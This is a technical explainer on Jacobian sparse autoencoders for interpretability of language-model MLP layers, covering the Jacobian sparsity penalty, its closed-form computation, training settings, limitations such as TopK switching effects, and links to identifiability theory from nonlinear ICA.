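# Jacobian sparse autoencoders and the training of sparsely connected feature dictionaries

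## Sparse activations and sparse computation

A Jacobian sparse autoencoder (JSAE) is a tool for studying how one layer of a language model computes some concepts from others. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse engineer trained neural networks from their internal numbers. An ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents those numbers at one point in the model as a short list of active features. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) placed one SAE before a layer and another after it, and trained the pair to make each output feature depend on only a few input features. The main open question about the method is how well these dependencies describe the model's own computation.

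### Activation vectors and the MLP layer

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. This list is the activation vector. In Pythia-70m, a small open model on which Farnik and colleagues ran many of their experiments, it has 512 entries. The model is a stack of blocks, and each block changes the vector in two ways: attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write both as additions to a running sum, the residual stream. In the standard layout the MLP layer comes after attention, while in the Pythia models the two run side by side on the same vector. Either way the MLP layer has one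 input vector $\mathbf{x}$ and one output vector $\mathbf{y}$ per token, and in models built like GPT-2 the formula is short:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_1, \qquad \mathbf{y} = \mathbf{W}_2\,\phi(\mathbf{z}) + \mathbf{b}_2$$

The matrix $\mathbf{W}_1$ maps the input to a wide hidden layer of neurons. The function $\phi$, the only nonlinear step, then transforms the value of each neuron separately (the Pythia models use a smooth function called GELU), and $\mathbf{W}_2$ maps the results to a vector of the original size.

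Studying such a layer neuron by neuron tends to fail because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. The likely cause is superposition: according to *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), a language model represents more features than it has directions, so the features have to overlap.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE spreads the overlapping features out in a larger space. Its encoder turns the activation vector into a much longer vector $\mathbf{s}$, almost all of it zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the original from that:

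$$\mathbf{s} = \mathrm{TopK}(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. The reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the sum of the active columns, each scaled by the matching entry of $\mathbf{s}$, plus a constant. Each entry of $\mathbf{s}$ is called a latent, and a feature is what a latent represents, such as Polish surnames. Whether a given latent represents such a clear concept is an empirical question.

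Training adjusts the weights to minimise the reconstruction error $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$. A dictionary for Pythia-70m with 64 latents per dimension has 32,768 latents in total. If all of them could be active at once, reconstruction would be trivial and the latents would mean nothing. Early SAEs kept most latents off with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute latent values to the loss. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. They objected that an L1 penalty shrinks every positive activation toward zero. TopK also lets the researcher choose the number of active latents directly, and in their comparisons it gave better reconstructions than the standard L1-trained SAE at the same sparsity.

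*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a looser version of the rule that keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ samples, so one token can have more than $k$ active latents and another fewer. JSAEs use the strict per-token rule, and its fixed count also caps the number of connections on each token.

The reconstruction is never perfect. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) wrote the activation as $\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, found that the error term $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ held 1–15% of the variance in their SAEs, and kept it as a separate node in their analysis. A graph that connects only latents omits this error. SAEs have other weaknesses too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls sparse dictionary learning a dominant approach to finding interpretable features, but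 adds that supervised methods often outperform it in applications.

### Two dictionaries around one MLP layer

The loss of an SAE does not depend on what the model does with a feature next. Farnik and colleagues study the MLP layer $f$ itself by training one SAE on its inputs and another on its outputs. The active latents before the layer, $\mathbf{s}_x$, then determine the active latents after it, $\mathbf{s}_y$, in three steps: decoding $\mathbf{s}_x$ with the input dictionary, applying the MLP layer, and encoding the result with the output dictionary.

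$$\mathbf{s}_y = f_s(\mathbf{s}_x), \qquad f_s = e_y \circ f \circ d_x$$

(Their full definition applies TopK once more at the start, which changes no values and saves a great deal of computation.)

With $k = 32$, there are at most 32 active latents on each side, giving up to $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ pairs, and in general every pair interacts. Slightly raising the value of one active input latent moves $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ along that latent's decoder direction. Through $\mathbf{W}_1$, this changes nearly all the hidden neurons, because nothing in SAE training aligns the direction with only a handful of them. $\mathbf{W}_2$ then combines the neurons' changes into one change in $\mathbf{y}$. Each output latent responds in proportion to the dot product of that change with its own encoder vector, and the dot product of two vectors with hundreds of entries is almost never exactly zero. So all 32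 active output latents move, some a lot and many only a little. Dunefsky and colleagues describe the same difficulty in terms of neurons. SAE features tend to be dense combinations of many neurons, so tracing one feature to another through an MLP layer may mean accounting for an infeasible number of them.

Training the dictionaries separately can also add connections that have little to do with the model. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCALAR* that a feature with a single latent in one dictionary may be split into several finer latents in the next, merged into a correlated feature, or missing. When a feature is split, one upstream latent connects to several downstream latents because the dictionaries divide features differently. They cite a circuit from Marks and colleagues in which several "plural nouns" latents from different layers interact densely, though a few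 shared latents might have been enough.

### The Jacobian

To count connections one needs a number for the strength of each. The Jacobian supplies it. It is the table of all the partial derivatives of the output latents with respect to the input latents, taken at one token:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}$$

Each row of the Jacobian corresponds to an output latent and each column to an input latent. Each entry is the rate at which the output latent changes in response to a small change in the input latent, with the other input latents held fixed.

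Suppose that on some token only two latents are active on each side, and that near the current values they obey

$$s_{y,1} = 0.9\,s_{x,1} + 0.01\,s_{x,2}, \qquad s_{y,2} = 0.4\,s_{x,1} + 0.7\,s_{x,2}$$

The Jacobian is then

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.01 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

Raising $s_{x,2}$ by 0.1 raises the second output latent by 0.07 and the first by only 0.001. A graph of this token could therefore omit the edge from the second input latent to the first output latent with almost no loss, but the other three edges are necessary. If the 0.4 entry were 0.02, two edges would be enough, because each output latent would effectively depend on only one input latent.

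With about 32,000 latents on each side, the Jacobian has roughly a billion entries per token, but TopK makes all but 1,024 of them zero. Any pair of TopK SAEs therefore has a very sparse Jacobian in a trivial sense, whether or not they were trained as a JSAE. Sparsity is more interesting within the block of 1,024 entries where both latents are active. Farnik and colleagues note that nothing makes these entries exactly zero, so they count entries close to zero, and the count depends considerably on the threshold.

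### Three things called sparse

Farnik and colleagues want $f_s$ to be computationally sparse, meaning that each input latent affects only a few output latents and each output latent depends on only a few input latents. Computational sparsity is easy to confuse with sparsity of the latents themselves. The term is also ambiguous, because the connections could be sparse on a single token or across all tokens.

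Having few active latents is a fact about representation. TopK guarantees it, and it holds however tangled the layer in between may be.

A token has few connections when only a small share of its 1,024 active pairs have a non-negligible derivative. The JSAE training penalty acts on this directly because it sums the absolute Jacobian entries for each token.

Having few connections over all tokens is a stronger property. An output latent has it if only a few input latents ever affect it. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with surnames. Suppose an experiment on one input finds that a latent for Polish surnames drives some latent after the MLP layer. The experiment cannot rule out that, on other inputs, a latent for English surnames drives the same output latent, or that the Polish one is active but has no such effect. An output latent that is active on 1,000 tokens, with three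 strong connections on each, may have three connections in total or as many as 3,000.

A sparse Jacobian on every token is compatible with both extremes, because the Jacobian is local. *MOSAIC* (2026), a paper on causal models of time series, makes this objection to Jacobian penalties in general: the same variable can have a non-zero entry at some points and a near-zero entry at others. One can average over many tokens, but Dunefsky and colleagues object that the average no longer shows how much a connection mattered on any particular input. For most pairs of latents, there is also little data from which to say what the connection does in general. Farnik and colleagues counted how often each pair had a non-zero Jacobian entry across 10,000 web documents. In layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the largest model they used, the median pair had 6 such entries and the mean was 119, so a small number of pairs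 have non-zero entries far more often than the typical pair.

Other papers use the same terms for different quantities. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls a crosscoder (a sparse dictionary that spans several layers) "computationally sparse" when its features interact little inside the MLP layer and one feature dominates at each neuron. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured how many edges of a model's own computational graph are needed to reproduce its output. Across 13 models, they found that computation was generally dense and that the density varied with the input. In OLMo2-7B, keeping about 30% of the edges recovered little more than the most likely next token. This doesn't contradict the JSAE results, because Kervadec et al.'s graph treats a whole MLP layer at each token as a single edge and so doesn't measure how latents interact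 inside it. But it is a reason not to assume that a model's computation must be sparse.

### Why few connections would help

Farnik and colleagues argue for sparse computation by comparing a Python function that takes 5 arguments and returns one variable with a function that takes 32,000. A programmer can reason about the first, but the second would be nearly impossible to follow even if every argument had a clear name. An ordinary SAE provides only the equivalent of clear names. They conclude that finding computational sparsity appears to be a prerequisite for solving interpretability.

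The comparison is slightly unfair to ordinary SAEs, because all but 32 of the function's 32,000 inputs are zero on any one token. Explaining a single prediction means dealing with 32 inputs, which is difficult but not hopeless. Only someone who wants to know what the function does in general has to consider all 32,000. The argument is therefore strongest for having few connections across all tokens, whereas the JSAE penalty works on one token at a time.

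One could also train the dictionaries as usual and discard weak connections afterwards. Marks and colleagues did this by estimating the causal effect of each latent and each edge on a chosen behaviour, such as matching a verb to its subject, and keeping those above a threshold. Farnik and colleagues object that nobody can list every task a language model performs. The objection is only partly fair, because Marks and colleagues also grouped text contexts automatically and extracted thousands of circuits without naming the tasks by hand. However, each of these circuits still covers only one group of contexts.

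A more radical option is to change the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero. For a set of simple Python tasks, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same training loss. This method requires training a new and very inefficient model, whereas a JSAE applies to a model that already exists. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also argue that circuits built on sparse activations are readable because they abstract away complicated computations, and may partly reflect the chosen abstraction. This criticism applies to JSAEs, because a single JSAE connection stands for the combined effect of a whole hidden layer of neurons.

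It was also not obvious beforehand that sparsely connected feature dictionaries exist. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) describes an earlier method that used the Jacobian between layers to choose new axes for the activations, so that features in adjacent layers would interact sparsely. The method isolated the relevant features in toy models, but in two small language models the interactions stayed relatively dense and the features were no easier to interpret.

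### From a sparse Jacobian to a sparse graph

The whole approach needs one more step, from small derivatives to missing dependencies. One direction is safe. If an output latent doesn't depend on an input latent at all, the derivative is zero everywhere, so a sparse graph always gives a sparse Jacobian. The converse can fail. Change the example above so that

$$s_{y,1} = 0.9\,s_{x,1} + \max(0,\; s_{x,2} - 3)$$

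On a token where $s_{x,2} = 1$, the derivative with respect to $s_{x,2}$ is exactly zero, so the Jacobian shows no connection. But raising $s_{x,2}$ to 5 would add 2 to the output. The Jacobian misses this dependence because it only measures the effect of very small changes.

If the map is linear, a zero slope at one point means no effect at any point, because the slope is the same everywhere. So a JSAE's sparse Jacobian indicates a sparse graph of dependence only to the extent that the map between latents is close to linear over the values the latents take. Farnik and colleagues report that most of the functions from a single input latent to a single output latent are linear when the other latents stay fixed.

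Linear relationships between inputs and outputs on each token would justify a graph for that token. A single graph for the whole layer would also require the slopes to stay roughly constant across tokens. For example, the product $s_{y,1} = s_{x,1}\,s_{x,2}$ is linear in each input when the other is held fixed, but its slope in $s_{x,1}$ equals $s_{x,2}$, so the slope is zero on every token where $s_{x,2}$ is off.

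## How the Jacobian penalty is computed and trained

Training a JSAE means computing the Jacobian on every token of every batch and adjusting both dictionaries to make its entries smaller. The language model stays frozen, and Farnik and colleagues look for a pair of dictionaries in which an existing MLP layer has few strong connections. One commenter on the blog post that announced the method, *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, objected that this seems to sparsify the autoencoders' computation rather than the language model's. The commenter is right that the model doesn't change, but its weights appear in the Jacobian alongside those of the SAEs, so how sparse the Jacobian can become also depends on the model.

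### The map from input latents to output latents

The full definition of the map between the latents has four parts, which apply from right to left:

$$f_s = e_y \circ f \circ d_x \circ \tau_k$$

The input decoder $d_x$, the MLP layer $f$ and the output encoder $e_y$ are the three steps described earlier, and $e_y$ includes the output SAE's TopK rule. The additional step, $\tau_k$, comes first and applies TopK to the input latents.

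Applying $\tau_k$ to $\mathbf{s}_x$ leaves its values unchanged, because $\mathbf{s}_x$ already comes from a TopK encoder, but it does change the derivative. Suppose an inactive input latent rises from 0 to 0.001. Without $\tau_k$, the decoder would add 0.001 times that latent's direction to $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and nearly every active output latent would change slightly. With $\tau_k$, the latent is set back to zero because 0.001 is smaller than the $k$ values that are already active, so the output latents do not change. The derivative of $\tau_k$ is therefore 1 for an active latent and 0 for any other.

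Farnik and colleagues include $\tau_k$ for speed, because it removes all but 32 columns of the Jacobian. They also point out that the removed derivatives would make little sense, since switching on one more latent would give $k+1$ active latents, which the input SAE can never produce.

### The loss

The loss adds the reconstruction errors of the two SAEs (as mean squared errors, MSE) to a penalty on the Jacobian:

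$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbf{x}, \hat{\mathbf{x}}) + \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbf{y}, \hat{\mathbf{y}}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|$$

The loss has no term for the number of active latents because TopK already fixes it. At most $k^2$ entries of the Jacobian can be non-zero, so dividing the sum of their absolute values by $k^2$ gives the mean absolute entry over the active pairs. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of this mean relative to reconstruction error. With $\lambda = 1$, lowering the mean by 0.01 offsets an increase of 0.01 in reconstruction error. With $\lambda = 0$, the two SAEs train independently as ordinary TopK SAEs.

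Farnik and colleagues use $\lambda = 1$ by default and 0.5 for Pythia-410m. They found that reconstruction at these values was still close to that of ordinary SAEs. The values do not transfer directly to other papers. For example, Fillingham and colleagues write the penalty as a plain sum, without the $1/k^2$, and searched for coefficients between 0.001 and 0.01.

The aim is to have few connections, but the penalty is on the absolute values of the Jacobian entries rather than the number of non-zero entries. Gradient descent can't use a count, because it stays the same when an entry shrinks from 0.9 to 0.1. The slope of an absolute value is the same at 0.9 as at 0.01, so the downward pressure on an entry doesn't fade as the entry gets small, whereas with squared entries it would. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same substitution. Its theorems on recovering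 hidden variables are about the number of non-zero Jacobian entries, but its image experiments penalise the absolute values.

*[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* tests about a dozen alternatives to the absolute value penalty and finds that one of them, SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation), gives a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. SCAD behaves like the absolute value near zero but levels off for large values, so it stops shrinking strong connections. The paper keeps the absolute value for simplicity, although this penalty shrinks strong connections along with weak ones, which makes it harder to tell a sparser Jacobian from a smaller one.

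### The Jacobian in closed form

The entries of the Jacobian follow from the chain rule. A small change in an active input latent $j$ reaches an active output latent $i$ by the route already described, and each stage contributes one factor:

1. column $j$ of the input decoder, $\mathbf{W}_x^{\text{dec}}$
2. the first MLP matrix, $\mathbf{W}_1$
3. the slope $\phi'(z_\ell)$ of the activation function at each hidden neuron $\ell$, where $z_\ell$ is the neuron's input
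4. the second MLP matrix, $\mathbf{W}_2$
5. row $i$ of the output encoder, $\mathbf{W}_y^{\text{enc}}$

The biases drop out because they are constant. Since $\phi$ acts on each neuron separately, the slopes form a matrix with zeros everywhere off the diagonal. Multiplying the factors for all the active latents together gives the whole block of non-zero entries at once:

$$\mathbf{J}^{(\text{active})} = \big(\mathbf{W}_y^{\text{enc(active)}}\,\mathbf{W}_2\big)\;\mathrm{diag}\big(\phi'(\mathbf{z})\big)\;\big(\mathbf{W}_1\,\mathbf{W}_x^{\text{dec(active)}}\big)$$

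The first bracket has $k$ rows and one column per hidden neuron, and the last has one row per hidden neuron and $k$ columns, so the product is a $k \times k$ matrix. The matrix $\mathbf{W}_y^{\text{enc(active)}}$ contains the $k$ encoder rows of the active output latents, and $\mathbf{W}_x^{\text{dec(active)}}$ contains the $k$ decoder columns of the active input latents. Fillingham and colleagues, who restate and extend the derivation, note that the diagonal matrix can be stored as a vector, so multiplying by it takes little compute.

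Written out for a single pair of latents, the formula is a sum over neurons:

$$J_{ij} = \sum_{\ell} a_{i\ell}\,\phi'(z_\ell)\,b_{\ell j}, \qquad a = \mathbf{W}_y^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{W}_2, \quad b = \mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{W}_x^{\text{dec}}$$

After training, $a_{i\ell}$ and $b_{\ell j}$ are the same on every token, and only the slopes $\phi'(z_\ell)$ vary. For GELU, the slope is close to 0 when a neuron's input is very negative and close to 1 when it is large and positive. The strength of a connection therefore changes from token to token only because different neurons are active.

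Suppose that two latents interact through just two neurons, with $a_{i\ell}b_{\ell j}$ equal to 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. On a token where both neurons have a slope of 1, the Jacobian entry is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. On a token where the second neuron is off, it is 0.5. The connection between the same two latents can therefore range from zero to fairly strong depending on the token. On the first token, the entry is zero even though both neurons respond to the input latent, because their effects on the output latent cancel. The penalty is the same for this cancellation as for a genuine absence of influence.

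The short formula depends on the simple structure of a GPT-2-style MLP layer. Gated MLPs, LayerNorm and attention need a longer formula or more computation.

### Size and cost

Without these shortcuts, the penalty would be impractical to compute. Farnik and colleagues describe a typical batch as having 1,000 tokens, with 32,000 latents in each dictionary. The full Jacobians for that batch have $1{,}000 \times 32{,}000 \times 32{,}000$ entries, or about $10^{12}$. Storing them at four bytes per entry would take around 4 terabytes, and training would need a new set at every step. The active blocks have only 1,024 entries per token, or about a million for the batch, which is a million times fewer.

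Computing even the small block with automatic differentiation would be slow because it would take $k$ separate backward passes through the network. The closed form takes three matrix multiplications and a few elementwise operations.

TopK also helps by giving every token a block of the same size. *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* explains that if the activation rule let the number of active latents vary, the blocks would have different shapes. The code would then have to mask the unused entries, and someone would have to decide how to divide the penalty between tokens with many active latents and tokens with few. According to the post, this is doable, but TopK makes it unnecessary.

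To compare training times, Farnik and colleagues trained ten JSAE pairs and ten ordinary SAEs on Pythia-70m. Each run used 100 million tokens and an RTX 3090 graphics card, with 16,384 latents per dictionary. A JSAE pair took 72 minutes on average and a single SAE took 33 minutes, with standard deviations below 30 seconds.

Training two ordinary SAEs one after the other would take 66 minutes, so the Jacobian term appears to add only about six minutes. The true figure could be higher, because a joint run can use one pass through the language model for both SAEs, while separate runs need one each. That saving would offset part of the time the penalty adds. The paper doesn't report the training time for a joint pair without the penalty, which would be a cleaner comparison. Either way, the added time is modest for anyone who already intends to train both SAEs.

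### An example with a rotated dictionary

A two-dimensional example shows the effect of adding the penalty to the reconstruction errors. Suppose the MLP layer copies its input near the current activation, so that $\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{x}$. The input dictionary has two latents, one along each axis. Let $k = 2$, and consider only tokens with $y_1 > y_2 > 0$.

One possible output dictionary also has its latents along the axes. Its latents are $s_{y,1} = y_1$ and $s_{y,2} = y_2$, so each output latent depends on exactly one input latent:

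$$J_{\text{axes}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A second output dictionary is the first one rotated by 45°. Its latents are $(y_1 - y_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(y_1 + y_2)/\sqrt{2}$, both of which are positive on these tokens. Now each output latent depends on both input latents:

$$J_{\text{rotated}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both dictionaries reconstruct $\mathbf{y}$ perfectly with two active latents. For $\mathbf{y} = (3, 1)$, the latents are 3 and 1 in the first dictionary and about 1.41 and 2.83 in the second, and both pairs decode to $(3, 1)$. The two reconstruction terms, which make up the whole loss for an ordinary pair of SAEs, therefore do not favor either dictionary.

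The sum of absolute entries does separate the two dictionaries, since it is 2 for the one on the axes and $4/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$ for the rotated one. After division by $k^2 = 4$, the penalties are $0.5\lambda$ and about $0.71\lambda$, so any positive $\lambda$ favours the axes. At a rotation angle $\theta$ between 0° and 45°, the sum is $2(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)$, which increases with $\theta$, so gradient descent starting from a partly rotated dictionary would turn it back towards the axes.

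Squaring the entries instead would not have worked, because the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) is $\sqrt{2}$ for both matrices and for every angle in between. It measures the Jacobian's overall size, regardless of whether that size is concentrated in two entries or spread over four.

The choice is easier in this example than in practice for two reasons. First, the reconstruction errors are equal, whereas in a real model the dictionary with the fewest connections will usually reconstruct somewhat worse, and $\lambda$ determines how much worse is acceptable. Second, the example fixes the input dictionary on the axes. If both dictionaries rotated by 45° together, the Jacobian would again be the identity matrix, with a total of 2. The penalty is lower when the two dictionaries match each other through the MLP layer, but on these tokens it cannot be used to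 identify the right matching pair.

### Decoder vectors of unit length

Rescaling the dictionaries can reduce the penalty without making the connections sparser. Halving the encoder vectors of the output dictionary on the axes and doubling its decoder vectors makes every output latent half as large but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The derivatives also halve, so their total drops from 2 to 1. Repeating this step would bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without removing any connections. Shortening the input dictionary's decoder vectors and enlarging its latents to compensate also lowers the derivatives.

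Farnik and colleagues rescale every decoder vector to length 1 at the start of training and after each step. They adopt the practice from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, who did not use a Jacobian penalty. Here it prevents both ways of lowering the penalty by rescaling vectors. In the input autoencoder, the length of the decoder vector directly affects the Jacobian and is now constant. In the output autoencoder, a latent with a decoder vector of length 1 has to take roughly the right value for the reconstruction to work, so halving the encoder vectors would ruin the reconstruction.

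The rule doesn't prevent shrinkage altogether. If the output latents in the example were 1% too small, the squared reconstruction error would grow by 0.01% of the squared length of $\mathbf{y}$, while the penalty would fall by 1%. A little shrinkage therefore always lowers the loss when the reconstruction is perfect to begin with.

### Training on the true activations

Farnik and colleagues first trained the pair as the definition of $f_s$ suggests. They encoded $\mathbf{x}$, decoded it to $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, ran the MLP layer on $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and trained the output SAE on the result. This was unstable because the output SAE's training data changed whenever the input SAE did. Early in training, the input SAE produced nothing meaningful, so the output SAE had nothing meaningful to learn. This in turn made the input SAE less stable through the Jacobian term.

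Farnik and colleagues switched to running the MLP layer on the true activation, so that $\mathbf{y} = f(\mathbf{x})$, which they consider more stable and more faithful to the model. Each SAE now reconstructs a vector that occurs in the unmodified model, and only the Jacobian term links the two SAEs.

After this change, the paper does not specify which $\mathbf{z}$ is used to compute the slopes $\phi'(\mathbf{z})$ in the penalty's closed form during training. In the derivation, $\mathbf{z}$ comes from the reconstruction, $\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{W}_1\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{b}_1$, and Fillingham and colleagues repeat it in that form. But in the final training set-up, the MLP layer runs on $\mathbf{x}$, which produces $\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_1$ as a by-product.

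Where the input SAE reconstructs well, the two should give nearly the same slopes. They still differ in meaning and in their effect on training:

| | Slopes at the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ | Slopes at the true activation $\mathbf{x}$ |
|---|---|---|
| What an entry measures | The effect of a latent when the MLP layer receives only what the input SAE captured | The effect of a latent when the reconstruction error remains part of the input |
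| Early in training | The slopes are unreliable, because $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is far from $\mathbf{x}$ | The slopes are those of the real model from the first step |
| Weights that the penalty can adjust | The output encoder, the input decoder and, through the slopes, the input encoder | The output encoder and the input decoder |

The last row follows from the formula. If $\mathbf{z}$ comes from the true activation, the slopes depend only on the frozen language model, so the only trainable parts in the product are $\mathbf{W}_y^{\text{enc}}$ and $\mathbf{W}_x^{\text{dec}}$. The first version also has a small mismatch because it takes the active output latents from $f(\mathbf{x})$, while $f_s$ would select them from $f(\hat{\mathbf{x}})$. When the two selections differ, the block is not exactly the Jacobian of $f_s$ at any point.

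### Warm-up and other settings

Farnik and colleagues increase the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ to its final value over the first 5% of training. They give no reason for this. *Training SAEs*, in the documentation of the SAELens library they built on, advises increasing an L1 penalty slowly because this often helps to avoid dead features, which are latents that never activate. That advice is about penalties on the latents themselves, but a similar argument may hold for the Jacobian. An output latent can have tiny derivatives because its encoder vector points in a direction in which the MLP output hardly varies. Such a latent is useless for reconstruction, and a strong penalty at the start might push latents into this state before they have learned anything.

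The penalty does not generally seem to cause latents to die. Zheng and colleagues compared the number of dead features in a JSAE, a TopK SAE and a BatchTopK SAE on GPT-2 Small, with 12,288 latents, and concluded that the JSAE was better at keeping its features active.

The remaining settings are close to those of an ordinary SAE. Each pair of SAEs trains on 300 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, excluding the copyrighted Books3 part. Both SAEs use $k = 32$. Each decoder starts as the transpose of its encoder, so each latent's encoder and decoder directions are initially the same. The optimiser is Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent. The learning rate rises to a maximum of $5 \times 10^{-4}$ over the first 1% of steps and falls over the last 20%.

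The paper gives the batch size as 4,096 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 8.4 million tokens. At that size, the whole run would take only about 36 steps, with fewer than two for the warm-up of $\lambda$. A batch of 4,096 tokens is much more plausible, as it would give about 73,000 steps, with a warm-up of around 3,700.

### Dependence through the choice of active latents

The penalty measures how strongly the active output latents respond to the active input latents, but not how the inputs affect which output latents are active. Farnik and colleagues don't discuss this as a limitation, but it follows from the way they differentiate TopK. An output latent in the top $k$ has the derivative of its encoder, one outside the top $k$ has a derivative of zero, and the formula holds the set of active latents fixed.

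For a small example, let two input latents be active and let the output SAE keep only one latent. Before TopK, the two candidates for that place have the values

$$p_1 = s_{x,1}, \qquad p_2 = s_{x,2}$$

With $s_{x,1} = 2$ and $s_{x,2} = 1.9$, the first candidate is larger and stays active. The active part of the Jacobian is the single row $(1, 0)$, in which the second input latent has no connections. If $s_{x,2}$ rises from 1.9 to 2.1, the first output latent falls from 2 to 0 and the second becomes active with a value of 2.1, so the input latent with no connections has changed the entire output.

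The first output latent disappears only because TopK keeps a limited number of latents. The MLP output $\mathbf{y}$ still contains as much of that latent's direction as before, so a graph of the model's computation could reasonably omit this dependence. But the graph should include the appearance of the second latent, because $\mathbf{y}$ now contains more of its direction.

Farnik and colleagues' measurements show some signs of the effect. They lowered input latents by 1, a large change given a median value of 2.5, and compared the resulting change in an output latent with the Jacobian entry. In a sample of 10,000 pairs from layer 3 of Pythia-70m, 2.1% formed a separate cluster in which the entry was near zero but the output latent changed considerably. In the examples they plotted from this cluster, the output latent typically stays almost constant until the input latent falls below some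 threshold, then jumps to zero. TopK is the only discontinuous step in $f_s$, so such a jump must come from the output latent dropping out of the top $k$.

The 2.1% figure covers only part of the problem because the pairs came from latents that were already active. The test could therefore detect an output latent switching off, but not one switching on. Each token has 32 active output latents and thousands of inactive ones, although most of the inactive ones are probably too far below the threshold for any single input to switch them on.

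The omission matters more for some questions than for others. Suppose that twenty input latents together activate an output latent for Polish surnames, but only one of them has a noticeable slope near its current value. The Jacobian would show a single connection, which correctly identifies what would make the output latent slightly stronger or weaker. Explaining why the output latent is active at all also requires the other nineteen, and the loss does not penalize having many such inputs.

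The closed form could cover some of these cases if it included the encoder rows of, say, the 32 candidates closest to the top $k$. This would give the slopes of their values before TopK, but it would double the size of the block. Another approach is to test the trained dictionaries with large changes. In their SCALAR benchmark, Fillingham and colleagues set input latents to zero, run the model segment again and re-encode the result, so output latents can enter or leave the top $k$.

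## Why a sparse Jacobian might select the right features

A pair of SAEs with a sparse Jacobian is easier to study, but it could still describe the MLP layer in terms of variables that the model never uses. The hope that sparsity also favours the right variables depends on two premises. The first is that the variables the model computes with interact sparsely. The second is that any wrong choice of variables mixes the true ones, as the rotated dictionary did, and that mixing adds connections. If both premises hold, the dictionaries with the fewest connections are the correct ones.

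Identifiability is the question of whether data and assumptions together leave only one possible answer. Zheng and colleagues list JSAEs among many uses of Jacobian sparsity in *Diverse Dictionary Learning* and say that a general identifiability theory is still lacking. The existing proofs mostly concern a simpler problem, in which one side of the map is visible.

### Recovering hidden sources

Nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent hidden sources $\mathbf{s}$ from observed mixtures $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{s})$ when $\mathbf{f}$ is unknown. For example, the sources might be animals in a safari park, and the mixtures might be recordings from several microphones. Without further assumptions, infinitely many sets of independent variables fit the recordings equally well. In *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022) proved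 that sparse connections between the sources and the observed variables can determine which set is correct.

Let $\mathcal{F}_i$ be the set of sources that affect the observed variable $x_i$ at any point in the data. Their main theorem compares the true map with an estimated map that fits the data perfectly, and makes four assumptions:

1. The true map is smooth and invertible, and its inverse is smooth.
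2. The slopes vary enough. If $x_i$ depends on $m$ sources, its row of the Jacobian takes $m$ linearly independent values at different points. A further technical condition rules out cancellations in the estimated map.
3. The estimated map has no more non-zero Jacobian entries than the true one, counting an entry if it is non-zero anywhere.
4. For each source $k$ there is a set $\mathcal{C}_k$ of observed variables that have only that source in common, so $\bigcap_{i \in \mathcal{C}_k} \mathcal{F}_i = \{k\}$.

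Under these assumptions, each estimated source is an invertible function of exactly one true source. The order of the sources remains unknown, and so does their scale, since an estimated source could equal the cube of the true one.

A small example shows why mixing usually costs connections:

$$x_1 = s_1 + s_2, \qquad x_2 = s_2 + s_3, \qquad x_3 = 2s_1 + s_3$$

There are six connections, and the fourth assumption holds. For example, $x_1$ and $x_3$ have only $s_1$ in common. Replacing $s_1$ with the mixed variable $t_1 = s_1 - s_2$, and keeping $t_2 = s_2$ and $t_3 = s_3$, gives $x_1 = t_1 + 2t_2$, $x_2 = t_2 + t_3$ and $x_3 = 2t_1 + 2t_2 + t_3$. These equations have seven connections.

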